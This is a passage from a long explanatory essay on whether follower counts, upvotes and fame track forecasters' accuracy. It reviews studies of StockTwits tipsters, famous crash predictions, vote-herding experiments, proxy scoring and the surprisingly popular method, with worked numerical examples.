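| Type | Share of users | Average monthly result of following them |
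|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0% |
| Antiskilled | 55% | −2.3% |

"Antiskilled" means that a reader could have profited by doing the opposite of what the user's tips recommended. The model gives each user a probability of belonging to each type, so it can estimate that about 28% of users are skilled without identifying most of them. Fewer than 3% were clearly skilled.

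The researchers then looked up how many followers 22,072 of these users had in February 2018. Users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. The paper shows this mainly in graphs, but it gives figures for one likely reason, how much people post. Users who posted twice as often had about 66% more followers. Users with ten times as many posts were 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled, 2.5 points more likely to be unskilled and 0.9 points more likely to be antiskilled. Users with a larger share of positive posts were also slightly more likely to be antiskilled.

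Follower counts on StockTwits therefore seem to measure output more than quality, much as karma does on Hacker News. It is less clear whether they would help someone choose between two tipsters who post equally often, because the main analysis of what attracts followers used posting habits as predictors but not skill.

The timing of the follower counts also limits what the study shows. Kakhbod and colleagues call the counts "out-of-sample" because they collected them about a year after the last posts, but many people had probably followed these users before or during the period in which the researchers measured skill. The study shows that StockTwits users hadn't gathered around the better tipsters by 2018, but it doesn't directly test whether someone with many followers today will give bad tips next year.

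Kakhbod and colleagues also report that skill persists, because users who looked skilled in the first year tended to look skilled over the whole period. But the whole period includes the first year, so the two estimates would partly agree even if all the differences between users were luck. Comparing the first year with only the later years would be a better test.

In July 2026 the Swiss Finance Institute summarised the study in *Finfluencers under the Microscope* and said that frequent, entertaining engagement seemed to matter most for popularity. The summary uses the same data, so it isn't a replication.

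Results may differ on sites where editors decide what to publish. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a study which found that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, one such site, correctly predicted share returns, and another which found that about 94% of professional analysts did. They also cite a paper in which StockTwits users did better than Seeking Alpha's, so it isn't clear that vetting improves accuracy.

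### When a famous hit is a bad sign

People can also become famous for one prediction, such as foreseeing a crash that almost everyone else missed. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that such a success can be evidence of poor judgment rather than unusual ability. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that those who do are more often people who overreact to signals.

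Suppose the market crashes in 5 years out of 100. A warning sign appears before four of the crashes, but also in 16 years without a crash, so the chance of a crash after the sign is 20%. Whenever the sign appears, Lena puts the chance of a crash at 20% and Max puts it at 80%. Nia has better information and can dismiss nearly all the false alarms, so she says 80% before the same four crashes and in only one other year. All three say 1% the rest of the time.

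| | False alarms at 80% | Brier score, all 100 years | Brier score, crash years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0 | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| Max | 16 | 0.114 | 0.23 |
| Nia | 1 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| Someone who always says 5% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.90 |

After a crash, newspapers will interview Max and Nia, and nobody will remember Lena. But Max is the worst forecaster of the four, worse even than the person who says 5% every year. Readers can't tell him apart from Nia by looking only at the crash years, because the two made the same forecasts in those years.

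A famous hit can be a good or bad sign of a forecaster's accuracy, depending on how many people like Max there are for each person like Nia. If there are equal numbers, those who called the crash have an average Brier score of 0.066, which is still worse than Lena's. They do better than Lena on average only if the Nias outnumber the Maxes by about three to one. Denrell and Fang's argument is therefore strongest in fields like economics, where reliable early signs of extreme events are scarce. It would be weaker for an engineer who warned that a particular bridge was unsafe.

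Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists gave to the Wall Street Journal. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, who predicted high inflation and came closest in the last survey. Sohn credited this partly to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

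A writer on Daily Speculations, a website about markets, fairly objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. Several extreme outcomes in three years may all come from one swing in inflation or interest rates. One analyst's record is also only an illustration. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these data, but they are too limited to show how large the effect usually is.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem affects any evaluation that starts with a disaster and then looks for people who predicted it. Its simulation compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's numbers. The extremist's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error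 of 1.16 against 1.35. If people check forecasts only after calamities, always predicting calamity is a good strategy. The remedy is to choose which forecasts to check by what the person predicted rather than by what happened. For Max, that means checking all 20 years in which he predicted a crash, including the 16 in which none came.

### Misses that cost nothing

Max can stay famous only if people forget those 16 years, and they usually do. Suppose a commentator makes twenty independent bold predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. There is an 88% chance that at least one will. The commentator's biography can then open with that success, and people will forget the other predictions unless somebody has kept a list.

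Even a well-known wrong forecast may do little harm to a forecaster's popularity. In March 2008 the television presenter Jim Cramer told viewers that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine", about a week before it collapsed. Smith and Wooten report that Cramer later defended this by suggesting that being too negative would have caused a panic. Viewers may have been watching for his jokes and his explanations of share prices, which were as good as before.

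Predictions about shares also rarely have a deadline, so a commentator whose favourite share has fallen can say that it will recover. Smith and Wooten studied baseball for this reason.

Competition for attention adds to the pressure. If a programme has room for only one guest, being slightly better than most other forecasters helps little, and being very different from them may help more. As in Aldous's simulated contest, the winner needn't be the best. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a model in which, with enough competitors, the one whose results vary most is likely to come first, even if their average is poor. Suppose 900 forecasters have results that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another 100 average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected number scoring above 4 is only about 0.2 in the first group, compared with about 2.3 in the second, although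 the first group is larger and has a higher average.

Commentators can also gain by exaggerating, as forecasters on a leaderboard can. CXO Advisory's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler that reaches the same conclusion about competing forecasters in general. A commentator who is neither foolish nor dishonest may privately think there is a 30% chance of a recession and still announce that one is coming, because being wrong would do them little harm and being right could make their career.

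Some famous forecasters earned their reputations through accuracy. Nate Silver became widely known for correctly predicting the winner in 49 of 50 states in the 2008 US presidential election and in all 50 in 2012. Denrell points out that Silver's 2012 predictions weren't bold, since many others were predicting much the same with less precision. The 50 state results are also far from 50 independent tests. But his fame at least came from a complete list of forecasts that anyone could check.

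### What audiences want, and what happens when they see the record

People may have good reasons to follow inaccurate forecasters. A reader can enjoy a columnist's explanation of how a parliament works without caring about the columnist's election forecasts. On StockTwits, some people may follow a tipster for company rather than advice, because they share habits such as buying shares that have just gone up. Follower counts include all of these people, so a weak link between follower counts and accuracy doesn't show that people are bad at recognising accuracy when they look for it.

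Famous people may also face harder questions, since a television host will ask about close elections rather than safe seats. That would lower a pundit's hit rate, but it doesn't account for the results above. The baseball predictions all concerned the same set of playoff games, and the StockTwits study compared each tip with an expected return. Tetlock chose the questions in his study, although some experts' fields may have been harder to predict than others.

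Listeners' reactions to confident advisers also depend on whether they can see the advisers' records. In experiments published in 2013, the psychologists Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who turned out to be wrong. When information about past accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence, whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record.

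Evidence of overconfidence may not always damage a person's reputation. In the same year, Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Moore reported three studies in which group members still viewed a colleague positively after learning that the colleague had overestimated their own ability. People may forgive a colleague they like more easily than an adviser whose mistakes cost them money. A pundit could get either reaction, depending on whether the audience wants company or advice.

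Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that platforms track the quality of tips and give badges to good tipsters, so that followers don't have to look up the records themselves. But a site that waited until it was nearly certain of a user's skill would give badges to fewer than 3% of users, and most skilled users would go without. With a lower standard, some badges would go to users who were just lucky, the same problem a badge for Polymarket's top earners would have.

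## Do upvotes go to the comments that prove right

An upvote applies to one comment, while a follower count depends on everything a person has posted. Readers who are bad at choosing whom to follow might therefore still be good at telling which of two comments about the same event will prove right. The most direct evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which researchers recorded what readers thought of a comment and whether it improved the readers' forecasts.

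### Anonymous tips in a forecasting tournament

In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) collected explanations that forecasters had written for their predictions and marked as potentially useful to others. Other forecasters then received these explanations as anonymous tips. One tip predicted that some foreign ministers would meet and say something hopeful about a summit, and linked to a Chinese news site as evidence.

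Forecasters rated the tips on a five-point scale, and each tip linked to the form where readers could change their own forecast. The researchers compared each tip's rating with its influence (how often readers changed their forecasts after seeing it) and its benefit (whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate).

| Comparison | Correlation | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and influence | 0.45 | 8,498 |
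| Influence and benefit | 0.06 | 4,317 |
| Rating and benefit | 0.01 | 4,317 |

Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after a highly rated tip, but those changes were hardly any more likely to be improvements.

Longer tips got much better ratings. The square root of the number of words correlated 0.59 with ratings and 0.24 with influence, but only 0.02 with benefit. Highly rated tips also tended to mention news articles and contain numbers, quotation marks and parentheses. Tips that improved forecasts used more adverbs, more words like "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions like "though" and "whereas".

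Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by June. The tips that readers rated highly were more like "Reuters (12 March) quotes him as saying he 'will not go'", while the tips that helped were more like "Unlikely, since his party has no obvious successor, though a bad budget could change that". These are only average differences, and many tips had both kinds of feature.

### How much of the result is noise

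A correlation of 0.01 doesn't prove that readers can't recognise a helpful comment, because benefit was very hard to measure and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

Schwartz and colleagues recorded benefit only as yes or no, because the size of a change depended on who made it and how long the question had left to run. Suppose the true chance of a treaty is 70% and a reader starts at 50%. A good tip that moves the reader to 70% improves their expected Brier score by 0.04, while an exaggerated tip that moves them to 95% worsens it by about 0.02. The yes-or-no measure counts both tips as helpful if the parties sign the treaty and as harmful if they don't.

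Many of the benefit scores also rested on a single reader's change of forecast. With 4,317 tips, the true value of the 0.01 figure could plausibly be between about −0.02 and +0.04. The range should be wider, because many tips presumably concerned the same events.

How strong a relationship this could hide depends on how reliable the benefit scores are, and nobody has published their reliability. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and their true correlation with benefit is 0.3. If the benefit scores have a reliability of 0.05, the observed correlation should be about 0.05, slightly more than the data seem to allow. If their reliability is only 0.01, the correlation should be about 0.02, which would fit the data well.

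The benefit scores weren't pure noise, though. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict benefit from a tip's wording and tested it on 500 tips that had each led to more than three forecast changes. Its predictions correlated with benefit at 0.21. A correlation can't exceed the square root of a measure's reliability, except by luck, so the reliability for these tips was probably at least 0.04. If these tips averaged about five changes each, the reliability for tips with one change could still be as low as 0.01.

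The model's success shows that the wording of the tips contained some clues about which ones would help. The fairest test would compare the model with the readers' ratings on those 500 tips, but the paper doesn't report how well the ratings did there. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence against a strong relationship between a comment's ratings and its helpfulness, but it can't rule out a modest one.

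### Helpful comments and correct comments

A usefulness rating differs from an upvote. These readers were also trying to make accurate forecasts, so they had more reason than most forum users to care whether a tip was good.

How much a comment helps a reader also doesn't measure the writer's accuracy. If Ben already thinks an event is 95% likely, a correct comment that it will happen can hardly improve his forecast. But a comment with the wrong conclusion can still help him if it links to a poll he hadn't seen.

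*Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) examined 200 explanations that forecasters gave for correct predictions and 200 for wrong ones. The two groups differed in length.

Explanations of fewer than about 20 words accompanied 78% of the wrong predictions and 65% of the correct ones. In a sample split evenly between right and wrong predictions, that means about 45% of those with short explanations were correct, compared with 61% of those with longer ones. A longer explanation was therefore a modest sign that the writer was right. In Schwartz and colleagues' data, length did not predict whether readers would benefit, perhaps partly because their study left out comments of fewer than ten words.

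Even so, the human ratings in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* had only a very weak relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts.

### What readers vote for

Most votes come long before anyone knows the outcome. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tracked articles on Reddit and Hacker News and found that over 95% of them had received more than 90% of their eventual votes within 12 hours. Comments probably follow a similar pattern, since few people return to old threads. Upvotes on predictions about next year can therefore correlate with accuracy only if voters have some foresight.

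Even if readers had excellent foresight, the correlation between upvotes and outcomes would be fairly low. Suppose half of a forum's predictions have a 60% chance of coming true and the other half have a 40% chance. If readers upvoted all the likelier predictions and no others, the correlation would be just 0.2.

Voters may be expressing agreement rather than trying to judge accuracy. In the Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's project, one user doubted that a site could stop people from voting by agreement, and suggested a downvote menu with separate options for "spam" and "disagree". Another said that opinions about Europe changed over the course of the European day. If readers upvote whatever they agree with, a comment's score depends partly on who is online when it appears. Both remarks are impressions, and nobody seems to have tested how much voting by agreement weakens the link between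 votes and accuracy.

There is better evidence about style. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 communities in 2020. They looked at which features helped a post reach the top quarter of scores in its community that month, allowing for the time of posting and the writer's previous scores:

| Feature of the post | Change in the odds of a high score |
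|---|---|
| Invites a broad discussion rather than asking for specific help | +43% |
| Easier to read | +40% |
| Contains more questions | −30% |
| More toxic | −5% |

Each figure is for a post one standard deviation higher on that feature. If a post had a 25% chance of a high score, a 43% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 32%.

Tentative wording also lowered a post's chances. This could put careful forecasters at a disadvantage, since Tetlock's experts who often wrote "however" tended to be less overconfident. But Goyal and colleagues studied posts, not comments, and didn't check whether the posts were right. They describe scores as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of accuracy. Their method also can't rule out every other explanation, such as the possibility that people who write clearly have better ideas.

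Other studies suggest that tastes vary between sites. The tournament forecasters preferred longer comments, but *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that readers of news comments preferred simpler, shorter ones. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that relevance and emotional tone were good predictors of a Reddit comment's score.

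People also upvote posts that entertain them. *Should You Take Investment Advice From WallStreetBets?* (Buz and de Melo, 2021) reports that of the 100 highest-scoring posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about shares, 32 were memes and only one carried the label for detailed investment research. A reader who sorted the forum by score to find good share tips would mostly find jokes and news.

### Votes that attract more votes

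A comment's early votes may also influence later voters. Researchers have to assign some early votes at random to separate this influence from the effect of the comment's quality.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly upvoted or downvoted comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. A random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and raised its final score by 25% on average. A random downvote attracted some further downvotes, but other users cancelled these out with extra upvotes.

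Sean Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the false votes drew attention to comments, which brought in more voters. The false votes also changed how people voted, and the researchers found little sign that this was because a different type of person was voting.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got different results on Reddit. They gave random votes to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later:

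| Experiment | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear effect on the average | −37% |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |

The way each site displayed comments may explain the disagreement. The news site ordered them by time, so an extra vote didn't move a comment up or down the page. Reddit ordered them partly by votes and showed only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread one early downvote could hide a comment from most readers. The averages on Reddit are also unstable, because most comments received no votes while a few received thousands.

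The effect may be weaker on a technology forum. On the news site, upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or information technology.

*LW anchoring experiment* describes a similar test on LessWrong by the writer Gwern, which used comments instead of votes. After publishing a post, he and some other authors tossed a coin. Depending on the result, they used a fake account to add a comment that began "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and gave a generic reason, such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting". They didn't cast the vote mentioned in the comment.

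A month later, the eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. Much of the gap came from one post with 120 points, without which the positive group averaged 33. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, or 20% without that post. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence, and it measured the scores of posts rather than comments.

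These experiments show that votes contain some random error, but not that the error is large enough to hide a link between votes and accuracy. If comments' scores typically differ from the average by a factor of nearly three, and a random half of the comments get a 25% boost, a correlation of 0.30 between votes and accuracy would fall only to about 0.298. Several early votes in the same direction could lower it more, particularly if the early voters share the same mistaken opinion.

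### Do the best-liked articles get the most votes

Position on the page can matter more than a single early vote. Stoddard compared Hacker News articles that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the main ranking, within half an hour of submission. Some started on the front page and others on the second, depending on which other articles were ranked at the time. The median final score was 35 for those that started on the front page and 5 for the others.

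A site could therefore give good articles low rankings by accident. To see how often this happens, Stoddard estimated how many votes each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it and had no sign of what others thought. He collected the votes every ten minutes for about two weeks, and separated the effect of an article's appeal from the effects of its position, age and current score. He couldn't directly check the estimates for Reddit and Hacker News, but the method worked well on data from an earlier music experiment in which some listeners had seen the songs in random order.

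Appeal and popularity were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. Few mediocre articles became very popular.

But "quality" in this study means appeal to voters, not truth. If an article's appeal correlated at 0.3 with its accuracy, and luck in placement was unrelated to accuracy, the correlation between popularity and accuracy would be roughly 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, so unequal visibility would weaken the relationship a little. Whether accurate comments got votes would depend mostly on whether readers found them appealing.

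The study also leaves out articles that almost nobody saw. Only about 1,500 of the 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News reached the main ranking. Stoddard cites an earlier finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) compared Reddit scores with the preferences of people who judged pairs of images in a game. A larger gap between two images' scores only slightly improved predictions of which one the players preferred.

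Some comments are also seen by more people than others. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) found that the average number of upvotes a comment received in discussions on the Guardian's website depended on where it came in the order of posting. An accurate comment that is posted after most readers have left may get no votes, even if everyone who sees it is impressed.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have taken predictions from ordinary forum comments, checked whether they came true, and correlated the results with upvotes, although several projects have come close.

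Buz and de Melo had 778,288 posts from WallStreetBets and later share prices. They found that when a day's posts about a share favoured buying, its price was higher a week later 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.7% after randomly chosen days. But they used upvotes mainly to exclude posts with a score below one, and they graded whole days rather than individual posts, so their results don't show whether popular tips did better than unpopular ones.

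The Reddit community r/RealOrAI may offer an easier test. Its members debate whether pictures and videos were made by AI. In some threads the person who posted the item already knows the answer, and a bot reveals it after 12 hours. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, found that 66% of comments with a reason and a clear verdict were right, while the community's overall verdict was right 72% of the time. A researcher could check whether the correct comments had more upvotes. The scores would have to be saved before the bot revealed the answer, since people may upvote a comment afterwards because it was correct. As with forecasts, the voters wouldn't yet know who was right, although judging a picture is different from predicting the future.

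This would be harder to do on Hacker News than on Reddit or LessWrong, which show comment scores to everyone. Hacker News publishes the points for articles, but only a comment's writer can see its points. Outsiders can see the order of comments on the page, but this is a rough substitute because it also depends on the comments' age. A proper study would need the site's help.

### A test that could settle it

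The simplest test would compare opposite predictions about the same event in the same thread. Suppose one commenter says a game will be out by Christmas and gets 140 points, while another says it won't and gets 12. If the game comes out in February, the less popular comment was right. A researcher could repeat this for many unrelated events and count how often the correct comment had more points.

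Comparing comments within a thread matters because 40 points may be a high score in a small thread and a low one in a huge thread. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, is a model for this. It ranks each comment's score against others in the same thread, and its statistics account for the dependence between comments in a thread.

The study would need to be large. The table shows how many independent comments would give it an 80% chance of detecting a relationship at the usual 5% significance level. The middle columns assume that half of all predictions come true:

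| True correlation | More popular half that prove right | Less popular half that prove right | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 47.5% | about 3,140 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 45% | about 780 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 40% | about 190 |

It would also take about 780 opposing pairs to distinguish a 55% success rate from a coin toss. Each pair should concern a different event, because predictions about the same event tend to be right or wrong together.

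The researcher also needs to know which outcome people expected. Suppose readers always upvote the side that a prediction market favours, and favourites win 70% of the time. The more popular comment will be right in 70% of pairs, but a reader who already knows the market price will learn nothing from the votes. The researcher could test whether votes add information by checking whether popular predictions come true more often than their prices implied. For example, a group of upvoted predictions with an average price of 60 cents might come true 65% of the time.

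Posting time could hide a real relationship between upvotes and accuracy. Someone who comments six hours into a thread may have read news that the first commenters hadn't, and so be more accurate, but will probably get fewer votes. The researcher should therefore compare comments posted at about the same time, or adjust for posting time.

Length needs a different approach, because whether to adjust for it depends on what the researcher wants to know. If longer comments are both more popular and more accurate, upvotes are a useful sign of accuracy even if voters notice only the length. Readers deciding which comment to trust therefore need the unadjusted result. Testing whether voters recognise accuracy itself requires comparing comments of similar length, so it would be best to publish both results.

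The scores should date from before the outcome was known, ideally from a copy saved a day or two after posting. Old archives aren't always good enough; Buz and de Melo warn that some scores in theirs were far too low. As in the grading procedure described earlier, the people who extract the predictions and decide what happened shouldn't see the votes or usernames. Careful checking took 13 minutes per event in the study with the Gemini models, so deciding 780 outcomes at that rate would take about 170 hours.

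Running the same test on LessWrong, where readers vote on agreement separately from ordinary upvotes, could also help explain the result. If agreement votes predicted the outcome and ordinary upvotes didn't, readers would have some foresight that the usual score doesn't show. If neither predicted it, adding agreement votes to other forums wouldn't help their readers find the better forecasters.

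## When agreement with the crowd is a sign of accuracy

In forecasting tournaments, people whose forecasts are close to everyone else's tend to be more accurate. Researchers can use this to estimate people's accuracy before any of the events have happened. Ratings and follower counts, by contrast, have turned out to be poor guides to accuracy.

### Scoring people before anything resolves

A proxy score is a Brier score with the crowd forecast in place of the outcome. If f is the person's forecast and c is the crowd's,

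proxy score = average of (f − c)²

and lower is better. In the original example, the crowd said 75%, Ana said 90% and Ben said 70%. Ana's proxy score is 0.0225 and Ben's is 0.0025, so Ben looks like the better forecaster while all four of their events are still open.

Ben also had the better Brier score once the events resolved, 0.19 against 0.21. The gap is the same as in their proxy scores, because three of the four events happened, exactly as the crowd's 75% implied. The proxy score can choose the wrong person if the crowd is further out:

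| True chance of each event | Ana's expected Brier score | Ben's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The two would tie if the true chance were 80%, halfway between their forecasts. Ben is better whenever the true chance is below that, and the crowd's estimate then only has to be below 80% as well to identify him. When two people disagree strongly, the crowd's estimate can be far from the true chance and still pick out the better forecaster.

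*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proved that this score rewards honest forecasts if the crowd is unbiased. An unbiased crowd's forecasts average 75% when the true chance is 75%, even if individual forecasts miss. Plain averages are often too close to 50% to meet this condition. In the paper's example, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time. Two people each see one private flip, and anyone who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%. If both see heads, their average is still 68%, but someone who knew both results would say 76%.

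The researchers therefore moved average forecasts away from 50%, replacing each average c with c² / (c² + (1 − c)²). If the 75% in Ana and Ben's case were a plain average, this formula would turn it into 90%. Ana's proxy score would then be perfect and Ben's would be 0.04, so the ranking can depend on how a site calculates its crowd forecast. The adjustment would be a mistake if both people had watched the same flip, and it may also be a mistake when forum users have all read the same article.

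### How well closeness predicts accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on 210 pairs of forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They compared each pair's proxy scores on up to 30 questions with their Brier scores on 30 others. With the full 30 questions, the person with the better proxy score also had the better Brier score 65% of the time. Scoring the first set of questions against real outcomes instead raised this only to 71%.

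Brier scores over 30 questions partly reflect luck, so both figures are too low. Witkowski and colleagues estimate that proxy scores picked the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores. A Brier score on one question favours whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, which is weak evidence of ability.

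In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) studied 175 people who each forecast 11 events in politics, economics and the COVID-19 pandemic five times, about three weeks apart. On the same questions, the correlation between people's proxy scores and their Brier scores was 0.66. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation averaged 0.44 when the researchers used proxy scores on five or six of the events to predict accuracy on the rest, across all 462 ways of dividing them. At that correlation, if you compared two forecasters, the one with the better proxy score would be more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time.

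Brier scores from the first group of questions predicted accuracy only slightly better than proxy scores did. But everyone in the study forecast the same 11 events, several of them tied to the 2020 US election, so one or two surprises could have changed the result.

The proxy scores were mainly useful for spotting bad forecasters. Someone who puts 95% on an event that everyone else thinks unlikely is usually making a mistake, but a gap of two or three points between people near the crowd forecast is little evidence of who is more accurate. The person with the best proxy score was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. Averaging the forecasts of several people with good proxy scores was no more accurate than averaging those of the whole crowd.

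Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used a simpler measure, which also works for people who give only yes-or-no answers. They calculated how often each person agreed with each of the others, averaged those percentages, and compared the result with the person's accuracy:

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
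| Diagnosing skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations compare agreement and accuracy on the same cases, so they are more comparable to the 0.66 than to the 0.44. People selected for their agreement on one set of cases did better than average on another set.

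Suppose a typical member of a group is right 70% of the time, and people make their mistakes independently. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with that member on 62% of cases (both right on 56%, both wrong on 6%). Someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on only 54%. If the typical member is right just 40% of the time, the more accurate person will agree on 44% of cases and the less accurate person on 48%.

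Agreement with the crowd is therefore a sign of accuracy only where most people are usually right. In cases where the majority is wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked", people with high agreement were not more accurate. Similarly, simulations in *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) suggest that people whose numerical estimates converge tend to be more accurate and competent, provided that the estimates are independent and unbiased.

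A forum may not meet these conditions. On StockTwits, where most users' tips seemed to be worse than useless, agreeing with the majority would probably be a sign of inaccuracy. A site should use resolved questions to check that its users are usually right before it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Why a good average is compatible with weak upvotes

A simple average of everyone's forecasts is hard to beat. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes a 1987 study in which the average guess of 56 students was better than all but one of their guesses. In a forecasting tournament run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the simple average scored at the 95th percentile, according to *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024). Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, reached the 98th percentile, and Metaculus reached the 99.5th. Some of the individuals who beat the average were presumably lucky,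 so fewer than one in twenty entrants may have been reliably better.

For Brier scores, the advantage of averaging follows from a formula:

crowd's Brier score = average of members' Brier scores − variance of their forecasts

The variance of Ana and Ben's forecasts is 0.01, which is why their combined forecast scored 0.19 when their own scores averaged 0.20. Variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. One forecaster can still beat it, particularly on a single question. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* found that the crowd's advantage over individuals was larger across a whole set of questions than on a single one.

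Upvotes don't have this advantage, partly because they don't show how sure people are. Suppose 60 readers think a game has a 55% chance of coming out by Christmas, and 40 think it has a 20% chance. The average is 41%, so the crowd forecast is that it probably won't. But if each reader upvotes the comment they think is more likely to be right, "It'll be out by Christmas" gets 60 points and "No chance" gets 40.

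Voters also work under different conditions from a tournament forecaster working alone, who writes down a number before seeing anyone else's and gets a worse score if it is wrong. A voter has just read somebody else's argument, can often see earlier votes, and loses nothing by being wrong. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* also found that seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites evidence that people often mistake confidence and talkativeness for expertise. Either trait could attract votes to a bad prediction.

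A forum could get some of the benefit of averaging by asking readers for a probability before showing them the comments. It could then average their answers into a crowd forecast, whereas we may learn very little from the same readers' upvotes.

### When the majority is wrong

Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

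To solve this, the researchers ask people what share of others will give each answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. They call this the "surprisingly popular" answer. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) reports results from a group of MIT students. Only 33% answered "no", but the students had expected 23% on average, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer, and it was correct.

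The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know why others would say Philadelphia, so they expect to be in the minority. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. People who don't know whether it is will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is therefore lower than predicted, although yes still wins the vote.

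Giving more weight to confident people doesn't solve the problem, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Over 490 questions on several subjects, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The reduction in errors was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The surprisingly popular method also helped with art prices. An average professional who was shown a $100,000 artwork had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals got this right only about 10% of the time. Most people assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap, and a vote counts that same assumption many times. The method classed a work as expensive if at least about 25% of people did.

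None of these tests involved future events. Prelec and colleagues note that the method can only find the answer that best fits what people already know. If nobody has heard that a game's lead programmer has just resigned, no way of counting votes will reveal the resulting delay. A forum would also have to ask voters how they expect others to vote, because upvotes alone don't show how many people expected to be outnumbered. Voters could lie, predicting low support for their favourite answer so that its real support looks surprisingly high. The researchers suggest discouraging this by scoring these predictions for accuracy.

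### The person who is rightly alone

Proxy scores have the same weakness as a majority vote. Here are the four people from the original example, whose events have now all resolved:

| | Proxy score (lower is better) | Relative score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cy | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| Ana | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| Dee | 0.16 | +0.08 |

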